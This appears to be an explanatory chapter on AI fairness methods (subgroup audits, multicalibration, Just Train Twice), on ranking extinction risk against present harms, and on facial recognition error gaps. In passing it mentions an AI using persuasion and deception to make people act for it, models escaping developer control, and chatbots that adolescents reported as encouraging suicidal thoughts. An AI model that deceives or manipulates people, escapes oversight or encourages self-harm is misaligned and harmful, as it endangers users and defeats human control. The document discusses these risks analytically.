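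Their test used data on 1,994 US communities. The system predicted which ones were among the 30% with the most violent crime, and the auditor compared false positive rates across groups defined by 18 attributes, mostly about race. With a fairness violation of 0.025, the system's error rate was about 12%. Removing the violation raised the error rate to about 21%, compared with 30% for a system that always predicts low crime. These figures come from the training data, so they don't show how well the fairness would carry over to new communities.

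The auditor's search is computationally hard in the worst case. If a system treats a group unusually, membership of that group helps predict the system's decisions. Finding a harmed group is therefore essentially the same problem as finding a rule that predicts decisions from protected attributes better than guessing. In the table above, neither race nor sex alone helps predict the decisions, but together they predict every one. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can always find such a rule, even if the rule is a simple combination of yes-or-no attributes.

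Like the simplex method, the search for harmed groups may run faster in practice than in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression as their auditor, and it found violations that the learner could then reduce. But a harmed group may still exist when such a search finds nothing. The auditor needs only people's protected attributes, their true outcomes and the system's decisions, so a company wouldn't have to reveal the rest of its data.

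### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, developed a related idea for systems that predict probabilities. A system is calibrated if about 30% of the people to whom it assigns a 30% chance of repaying a loan do repay. Multicalibration requires this within every sufficiently large group S that a chosen class of tests can pick out. For each prediction v,

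|v − average true probability among members of S who receive prediction v| ≤ α,

although the definition lets a fraction α of each group be an exception.

This is stricter than being right on average. Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% chance of repaying. If a system predicts a 100% chance for half of them and a 0% chance for the other half, it is right on average for the group, but every individual prediction is wrong.

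Ordinary calibration can also hide qualified people. Suppose a community has 100 loan applicants. The 40 who have held the same job for years each have a 90% chance of repaying, and the other 60 each have a 10% chance. A bank that predicts 42% for everyone is calibrated for the community as a whole, but it will probably refuse the 40 who are likely to repay. Multicalibration rules out this uniform prediction if the class of tests includes one for long employment.

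Hébert-Johnson and colleagues achieve multicalibration with a correction loop:

1. Give everyone a prediction of 50%.
2. Take the members of one group who share the same prediction, and compare that prediction with their actual rate. Skip sets that are too small.
3. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, shift the predictions for those people by the difference.
4. Repeat for other groups and predictions until nothing needs correcting.

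In the loan example, the loop might make three corrections. The last column shows how much each correction lowers the total squared error, the sum of (prediction − true probability)² over all applicants.

| People corrected | Number | Old prediction | Actual rate | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole community | 100 | 50% | 42% | 0.64 |
| Long-employed applicants | 40 | 42% | 90% | 9.22 |
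| Members of the community still at 42% | 60 | 42% | 10% | 6.14 |

Shifting the predictions for n people by d lowers the squared error by n × d². The error starts at 16 here and ends at zero. Every correction lowers it by at least some minimum amount, and it can't fall below zero, so the loop must eventually stop.

In practice, engineers see whether people repaid, but not their true probabilities of repaying. Each correction affects which sets the loop checks next, so reusing the same data could make the corrections fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use methods from differential privacy to limit this risk. The data required grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the basic algorithm's running time grows in proportion to that number. Avoiding that growth in running time is, in general, as hard as the auditor's search.

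Multicalibration hardly reduces accuracy, because its corrections move predictions closer to the truth. Requiring equal error rates can move them further away. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay–Sachs, a genetic disease that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. A company that understated their risk to equalise false-alarm rates would give them worse information.

Multicalibration, like group DRO, takes the recorded outcome as given, so it can't correct a badly chosen target such as healthcare costs. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues recognise that their method doesn't address unfair data and that past discrimination may justify preferential treatment.

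### Adversaries in fairness research

Several founders of this work came from cryptography and complexity theory, including Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum, who helped develop multicalibration, and Cynthia Dwork, who had worked with Reingold on a 2012 definition of individual fairness. Cryptographers consider a random number generator secure if no efficient test can distinguish its output from true randomness. Similarly, a predictor is multicalibrated if no test in a stated class can find a group for which its predictions are wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a simpler version of their algorithm restates an earlier result about which distributions efficient tests can tell apart.

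Fairness research therefore uses adversarial reasoning, as safety research does. But a fairness auditor chooses whom to examine and can't alter anyone's data, while an attacker on an AI system chooses or changes the input.

### Protecting groups without labels

Searching for groups requires records of the attributes that define them, and many online services don't have such records. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, instead limit the loss of any group above a minimum size, whoever its members are. If a group makes up a share a of the population, they prove that its average loss is at most

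the maximum, over all Q with χ²(Q, P) ≤ (1/a − 1)², of E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q.

Here χ² measures how far the distribution Q is from the actual one, P. Lowering this maximum lowers the limit for every group of at least that size. CVaR gives a similar guarantee, but Hashimoto and colleagues' version gives even more weight to the highest losses. For a given cutoff η, training minimises

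E[max(ℓ(f(x), y) − η, 0)²],

so losses below the cutoff don't count and the excess above it is squared.

They were also concerned that unequal service can get worse over time. In their model, the number of users in a group changes each round according to

next round's users = current users × share who stay + new users,

and the share who stay falls as the group's loss rises. Suppose each of two groups gains 1,000 new users per round, and the share who leave equals the error rate. A group with a 10% error rate will settle at 10,000 users, and one with a 25% error rate at 4,000. The second group then supplies only 29% of the data for the next model. If the engineers minimise average loss, that model may serve the group even worse, and more of its members will leave.

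Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Under ordinary training, random fluctuations were enough to start the spiral, and in most runs accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Their method kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

They also tested autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African American English and standard American English. Online workers used the systems to retype tweets in one dialect or the other. For tweets in African American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who said they would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for standard American English. This is modest evidence, because the workers were copying tweets written by other people, and the researchers used the workers' answers to simulate the long-term changes in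 user numbers.

### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simpler method that needs no group labels on the training data. Engineers train a model briefly with ERM and list the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model on the same data, with each listed example repeated many times. The method works if the first model learns the misleading clue, such as the background in Waterbirds, because its errors will then include many examples in which that clue fails.

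| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR training | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, with training labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Liu and colleagues report that Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average. CVaR training did less well, apparently because it kept changing which examples it emphasised. In Waterbirds, it sometimes gave extra weight to as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, compared with nearly 90% for Just Train Twice.

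The main objection to such methods is that a high loss may come from a mistake in the data. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that outliers planted by an attacker can look just like a minority group. Under their rule with a cutoff of 1, the single loss of 10 among the ten losses in the earlier CVaR example accounts for 94% of the total. If that case is mislabelled, training will mostly fit the model to an error. Just Train Twice has the same problem. If 5% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 240 images would be mislabelled, compared with only 56 images of waterbirds on land. A good first model's predictions would differ from most of the wrong labels, so those images would be repeated many times in the second model's training data.

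The selection was imprecise in Liu and colleagues' own experiments, where the worst group supplied 19% of the repeated examples in Waterbirds and only 2% in MultiNLI. Many of the other repeated examples came from groups on which the first model also did poorly, so they weren't necessarily noise. Replacing each repeated Waterbirds image with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, which suggests that the mix of groups matters more than the particular images. But these data sets are fairly clean, and the main experiments didn't add wrong labels.

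The method also relies on some group labels, which Liu and colleagues used on a validation set to choose the training settings. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. But a few labels may be enough. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, Ghosal and Li (2023) used a small labelled sample to estimate the probability that each training example belonged to each group. With labels for 5% of the Waterbirds validation set, about 60 images, their method reached 89.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 76.0% for Just Train Twice.

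### Small groups and chance

A search can also flag groups that aren't badly served. If a system makes 5 errors on 50 people, its observed error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3% to 22%. With 500 errors on 5,000 people, the interval is about 9% to 11%.

Looking for the worst group makes this uncertainty more serious. Suppose 100 separate groups of 50 people all have a true error rate of 10%. Any one of them has only a 2.5% chance of showing 10 or more errors, but the chance that at least one does is

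1 − (1 − 0.025)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

An auditor who reported only the worst group would probably give an error rate of at least 20%, twice the true rate. The usual remedy is to find the group in one sample and measure its error rate in another. This works for large groups, but the data may include only 50 people from a small one. For this reason, Kearns and colleagues criticise an earlier method that searched all possible subgroups. Their own restrictions make false discoveries less likely but leave very small groups unprotected.

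### When the population changes

Even a reliable audit can become outdated. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from standard data sets and found that group fairness measures varied widely between samples, even for the same model. They propose reporting the largest fairness gap over all populations within a chosen distance of the data.

Their guarantee assumes that group labels and recorded outcomes are correct, so it can't be used to find an unlabelled group. It also assumes that each group's share of the population stays fixed and only people's other characteristics change. It therefore wouldn't cover the case Hashimoto and colleagues describe, where users leave and the groups' sizes change.

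### Who should name the groups

Another view is that the people affected by a system should name the groups, because an algorithm can search only recorded attributes. In Törnberg's tests, for example, language models penalised African American English but not Black names. An auditor whose data contained names but not dialects would have missed the harm, whatever the search method. Someone who writes in the dialect might have suggested testing how the models treat it.

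A group that an algorithm finds may also have no social meaning. Hashimoto and colleagues caution that the minorities their method protects may not match the groups known to suffer from past discrimination, and they consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions. In *DeGraffenreid*, by contrast, the plaintiffs already knew which group had lost its jobs, but the court refused to recognise that group.

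People can't always see a pattern that affects them. A rejected applicant rarely knows who else was rejected, and people who share an unusual combination of attributes may never meet. Consulting affected people can also favour groups that are already well organised. An algorithmic search could find patterns that nobody would have reported, and the people affected could then help judge whether those patterns reflect real harm.

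Naming a group in advance also makes the evidence stronger. If Black women over 65 say a system fails them, and an audit then finds 10 errors among 50 of them instead of the expected 5, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad only 2.5% of the time. If an algorithm had picked the same group as the worst of 100, those 10 errors would be weak evidence.

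## Total expected harm and the distribution of harm in ranking AI risks

Suppose a community of 1,000 people faces two risks and can remove only one. Risk A has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Risk B will kill 8 members of a particular group of 100, though nobody knows which 8, and can't harm anyone else.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 8 |
| Highest risk to any one person | 1% | 8% |
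| Chance that nobody dies | 99% | 0% |

Risk A ranks first by expected deaths, but B does by highest individual risk. Much of the argument between AI safety and fairness researchers over priorities has this form, with human extinction as risk A and harms to particular groups as risk B.

The ranking can easily change. If the chance of A is below 0.8% instead of 1%, B has more expected deaths. B also moves ahead if deaths in the group of 100 count for slightly more, perhaps because its members are already disadvantaged. If each of their deaths counts as much as w deaths elsewhere, the weighted totals are

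0.01 × (900 + 100w) = 9 + w for A, and 8w for B,

so B comes first once w exceeds 9/7, or about 1.29.

A ranking of risks also doesn't show where money would prevent the most harm. Suppose the same money could either cut the chance of A from 1% to 0.9%, saving one expected life, or prevent four of the deaths from B. Someone who cared only about total expected harm should spend it on B.

### The case for totals

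The argument for expected harm starts from the idea that every death matters equally, regardless of who dies or how many others die. On this view, a harm doesn't matter less because it is improbable or because everyone shares the risk. The 100 people in the group also face risk A, so removing it protects them too.

Counting the lives of future generations equally raises A's expected loss from 10 lives to 100, if the 1,000 people would otherwise have 9,000 descendants. B would then rank first only if the chance of A fell below 0.08%, or if each death in the group of 100 counted as much as 14 deaths elsewhere.

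Nick Bostrom applied this argument to humanity in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, with lives of 100 years, the number of future lives would be

10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶.

If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing its risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out the settlement of other planets.

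This argument supports maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an "OK" outcome. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* explains that an OK outcome is any outcome without an existential catastrophe, meaning either extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom rejects maximin because no option rules out extinction, so people who followed it would have to choose whatever is best if extinction is coming anyway, which would be to enjoy the time they had left.

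Some people reject the argument from future generations because they don't think failing to create a person harms anyone. They can still worry about extinction, but their total includes only the harm to people who are alive or will exist anyway.

In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, who also care about the far future, raise a different objection. They argue that maxipok depends on futures being either very good or very bad, with little in between. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and surviving futures are worth 20 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 to the expected value, while raising the average worth of surviving futures by one point adds 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If those futures were already worth 95, the first change would add 0.95, slightly more than the second. Maxipok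 also ignores how benefits are shared in any future that counts as OK.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Against Maxipok* replied that Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so it should be judged by how often it is good advice compared with other simple rules. This is a fair defence, but a rule of thumb gives people less reason than a strict principle would to treat extinction as the only risk that matters.

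### Disputed probabilities and repeated harms

Expected harm is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it, and estimates of extinction risk vary widely. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. In an older survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was 5% for outcomes such as extinction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) disputes two prominent 2025 forecasts that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete.

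With about 8 billion people alive, the choice of probability matters more than anything else in the calculation.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people now alive |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 5% | 400 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 |

"Extremely unlikely" could describe either of the last two rows, or a chance of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 8 million expected deaths. A sceptic therefore needs to give at least a rough probability before concluding that present harms are greater.

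In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review therefore offers some reassurance about those models, but much less about more capable ones.

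Harms that have already occurred are easier to establish, and they often fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose the group of 100 faces five independent risks like B, each with an 8% chance of killing any given member. A member's chance of dying from at least one of them is

1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%.

Together these risks would kill about 34 people, far more than A's 10 expected deaths. Yet an analyst who listed the five separately would put each below A. Rankings by total harm depend partly on how analysts divide harms into categories, and harms from many separate systems are especially likely to be listed separately. Analysts could avoid this by adding up the risks each person faces before ranking them.

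None of this justifies giving uncertain risks zero weight. A rule based only on documented harm would give no weight to extinction, however likely it became.

### The distraction argument

Richards and colleagues wrote their essay after leading AI scientists and executives declared in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They argue that making this a priority would divert effort from present problems, including biased decisions, surveillance and the loss of jobs. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and funders must choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Laws designed for a rogue superintelligence might also make other problems worse. For example, restrictions on releasing models openly could hinder transparency or protect monopolies.

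Some critics of prioritizing extinction risk compare the argument for it to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. If extinction is infinitely harmful, any probability above zero makes it the top priority. The comparison is a good objection to treating the harm as infinite. It is weaker against Bostrom, who uses finite figures, but it still has some force because with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 million lives. It has no force against someone who thinks the chance is 10% and counts only people now alive.

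Richards and colleagues also expect warning signs. To do without people, an AI would need an economy that ran without them, including automated mines, power stations and chip factories. Each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene. Häggström answers that an AI without robots could use persuasion and deception to get people to act for it. Richards and colleagues would respond by tackling manipulation by today's systems. That work is useful in either case, but may not be enough against a much more capable system. They want research on extinction to continue, but with less priority.

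Whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another is an empirical question. Häggström points out that concern about extinction could instead increase interest in all the effects of AI, and that some of that interest could benefit ethics research. He cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose after extinction became a major news story that spring, though the release of GPT-4 at about the same time could explain some of the increase. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethical problems.

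### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on a larger scale in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Others read about its benefits or immediate harms, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

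Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The third experiment reused measures from the first two.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
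| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 fits the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many effects they had tested (adjusted P = 0.051), and it didn't recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 and 0.25 points on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

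These results are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about priorities, because participants can rate both kinds of harm highly, while funders and parliaments have to divide limited money and time between them. The experiments also measured opinions immediately after a single exposure, whereas the distraction argument concerns years of coverage and lobbying.

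Talk of extinction may also attract less attention than its critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that it has not led to sustained public mobilisation, while concern rises when campaigners discuss nearer harms such as lost jobs or damage to mental health.

### Do safety researchers count harm only when majorities suffer it?

Some critics accuse safety researchers of ignoring harm until it threatens people like themselves. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collect complaints from each side in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, while stressing that the two camps are stereotypes. One complaint is that a focus on extinction shows a lack of care about harms to minorities. Another is that wealthy people worry about extinction rather than other AI risks because AI is unlikely to harm them unless it harms everyone else first.

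Ranking risks by total expected harm puts minorities at a disadvantage in one respect, even if every person counts equally, because a harm confined to a small group can't affect more people than the group contains. Measured by expected deaths among people now alive, the certain death of everyone in a group making up 1% of humanity ranks equal to a 1% chance of extinction. Few people who care about distribution would accept that ranking. The critics are therefore right that this method tends to rank harms to minorities lower, but the arithmetic produces that result whatever the researchers' motives are.

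Safety researchers can reply that preventing a catastrophe would protect minorities too. Bristow and colleagues summarise these researchers' own complaint as a worry that working only on present harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. But Häggström finds that safety researchers almost never object to ethicists' work, and that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who considers AI replacing humans a more serious threat than discrimination but says discrimination needs urgent action.

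Bristow and colleagues argue that safety research mainly expresses utilitarian values, while ethics research gives priority to equality or to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. They also consider the perceived likelihood of uncontrollable AI one of the root differences. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion has little reason to work on it whatever their moral theory, but an estimate of 10% gives even a person who cares only about the worst-off reason to worry. Better evidence about the probability could therefore bring the two sides closer without either changing its values.

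### Small rates and very large numbers of users

A present harm can also have a very large total if enough people use a system. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so this was at least

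0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. The two groups overlap.

Detection errors matter a great deal when the rate is this low. Suppose 0.1% of users are at risk, and a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It will flag about 0.14% of users, more than a third of them by mistake. OpenAI says that its method produces false positives and that the estimates could change materially.

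The 1.2 million are people who showed signs of distress, and ChatGPT didn't necessarily harm any of them. Some may have received useful help. OpenAI's automated tests rated 91% of its updated model's replies to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide as meeting its standards, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen the test conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% can't be used as the failure rate for the 1.2 million. The company also estimated that failures in real use had fallen by 65%, but it didn't publish the rate before or after, so readers can't work out how many people still received a bad reply. If only 1% of the 1.2 million did, that would be 12,000 people a week.

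OpenAI did not say who these users were. Someone concerned with distribution would want to know their ages, whether they had other sources of help, and whether the model failed some groups more often. The nearest evidence concerns a much broader group, young people who ask chatbots for advice when they feel sad, angry, nervous or stressed. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. An estimated 19.2% had asked a chatbot for such advice, including 25.0% of girls and young women and 24.1% of those aged 18 to 21. Asking was also more common among those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health.

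Of those who had asked a chatbot for such advice, 63.3% had told nobody, so parents and doctors would often have no chance to correct bad advice. McBain and colleagues also found that the odds of asking at least once a month were about five times as high for Black users as for white users. But the sample included only 16 Black users, and the margin of error runs from 1.4 to 21 times.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites more direct evidence of harm. In a survey of 3,466 US adolescents, 13.0% reported that a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts, and younger adolescents reported this more often than older ones. The survey relied on the adolescents' own accounts, so it can't show what the chatbots wrote. If the pattern is real, the harm falls most heavily on the people least able to recognise bad advice. Ranking risks either by total expected harm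 or by how the harm is distributed would then make this one a priority, because the possible total is large and the people affected are especially vulnerable.

### What the law counts

Recent American laws on advanced AI use thresholds for total harm. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final New York law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. The earlier version had a threshold of 100 deaths (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

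The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish how they manage such risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

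This definition does not measure expected harm. It sets no minimum probability beyond "foreseeable and material", and 51 deaths count the same as extinction. It also does not depend on who would die. The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up one person at a time. If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 separate suicides, the total would be 20 times the threshold, but the deaths would probably count as 1,000 incidents. Victims' families could still sue under other laws, which the Act leaves in place.

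Under US discrimination law, liability can instead depend on how a practice's effects are distributed. Under disparate impact doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, but the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative with less effect on the group.

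The four-fifths rule, which Bommasani and colleagues applied to hiring models, comes from federal guidelines issued in 1978. It sets a warning level of 0.8 for the ratio between two groups' acceptance rates. If an employer accepts 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which suggests a disparate impact. The ratio doesn't account for the number of people affected, though courts also consider whether a disparity could be due to chance.

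The rule can also miss large differences in rare harms, because it compares rates of favourable outcomes. Under risk B, 92% of one group and 100% of another survive, so the ratio is 0.92, well above 0.8. The rule was never meant for risks of death, but the same problem arises in hiring. If a hiring system rejects 2% of one group and 4% of another, the second group is twice as likely to be rejected, yet the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.98.

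In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers, but they get less government help with cases that depend on expensive statistical evidence.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers both large-scale harm and discrimination. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale threats to public health, safety and fundamental rights. For systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, developers must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and, where appropriate, report how well the system works for particular groups. A single death can count as a "serious incident" under the Act.

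The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for hiring.

American rules may change too. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. How the bill treated scattered harms would depend largely on whether "unsafe" covered many separate injuries as well as a single disaster.

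## Facial recognition failures under three readings

Facial recognition is a good case for comparing the three ways of judging failures. Researchers have measured its average accuracy and its error rates for different groups for years, people have strong reasons to deceive it, and its mistakes have helped put innocent people in jail.

### Matches and thresholds

A face recognition system converts each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar any two photographs are. In one-to-one matching, or verification, it compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. In one-to-many matching, or identification, it compares one photograph, the probe, with a whole collection, the gallery. A police gallery might hold mugshots of everyone the police have arrested.

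The operator sets a threshold, and the system reports a match when a score exceeds it. A false positive is a match between two different people. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common, so either error rate means little without the other.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a dispute over thresholds. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition to compare members of Congress with a gallery of mugshots and got false matches for 28 of them, disproportionately people of colour. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, although the documentation recommended 99% for police work. It added that a gallery with many people of colour would produce more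 false matches for politicians of colour. These are fair criticisms of the test, but a police force that left the default in place would have had the same problem.

Searching a gallery also multiplies the chances of a mistake. If each comparison has a probability p of a false positive, and the gallery holds N other people, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p at one in a million and a gallery of 1.6 million, the chance of at least one false match is about 80%. With a gallery of 19 million, roughly the number of images in the UK police database, a search would return 19 false matches on average. Keeping the chance of any false match to 1% at that size would require a p of about one in 1.9 billion. The formula assumes that a search is a series of independent comparisons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some systems search in other ways, so engineers have to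 test searches separately.

### Average accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition systems that companies submit on photographs that are not public. The Federation of American Scientists gives these results for the best system in each test.

| Test | False positives | Correct matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two good portraits, January 2025 | 1 in 33,000 comparisons | 0.13% (about 1 in 770) |
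| Searching 1.6 million mugshots, 2025 | 0.3% of searches (about 1 in 330) | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) |
| Comparing two mugshots, March 2026 | 1 in a million comparisons | 0.2% (1 in 500) |

The 2026 system misses more matches than the January 2025 one, but its limit on false positives is about 30 times stricter and the photographs are different, so this isn't evidence of a decline. Between 2020 and 2025, the error rate fell by a factor of three for comparing portraits and five for searching mugshots. NIST has found that errors roughly halve every two years over the long run, which would be a 5.7-fold drop over five years. Mugshot searches improved at nearly that rate, and portrait comparisons improved more slowly.

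All these tests use cooperative people and decent cameras. When the system that performed best on mugshots matched kiosk photographs with visa photographs, its rate of missed matches rose about 18-fold, from one in 500 to one in 30. The Federation of American Scientists considers an increase of this size fairly typical, and kiosk photographs are still much better than most surveillance images. Nobody has a good estimate of accuracy on the worst images, because researchers lack large collections of them with known identities.

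The choice of denominator also affects how accurate a system appears. A police trial in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in real time and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). That is about one incorrect alert for every 153,000 faces, or one for every 14 arrests. A passer-by might care more about the first figure, while someone the police have just stopped would care more about the second. A civil liberties group disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

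Engineers who see the problem as inaccuracy would replace old algorithms, install better cameras and refuse to search with poor images. The Federation of American Scientists also wants software that estimates whether an image is good enough for a reliable match and warns the user if it isn't. This is sensible, since very poor photographs appear in several of the known wrongful arrests. But better accuracy may not reduce the total number of mistakes. If the error rate halves and police then run three times as many searches, errors rise by 50%. Better photographs also do little to reduce the largest differences between groups.

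### Differences between groups

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made these differences famous. It tested three commercial systems on photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The usual objection is that the systems were classifying gender, not identifying people. A system can get a woman's gender wrong and still match two photographs of her correctly, so these figures don't measure the risk of a false match. They are also out of date, because Microsoft greatly improved its results for Black women soon afterwards by balancing its training data. The study's method of checking combinations of skin type and gender, instead of each alone, is less dated.

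NIST has since tested recognition itself. For false positives, it compares good frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. Each system uses a single threshold that allows one false positive in about 33,000 comparisons overall.

The Federation of American Scientists used these data to compare two groups on the system that ranked first in March 2025. It wrongly matched about one pair in 50 among West African women over 65, and about one in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Before rounding, the women's rate was 358 times the men's. Across the ten best systems, false positives were on average 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. Multiplying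 these three averages gives 307. The 358-fold gap may therefore be mostly the three separate gaps multiplied together, with little extra disadvantage for people who belong to all three groups. However, the averages cover ten systems and use a slightly different age comparison.

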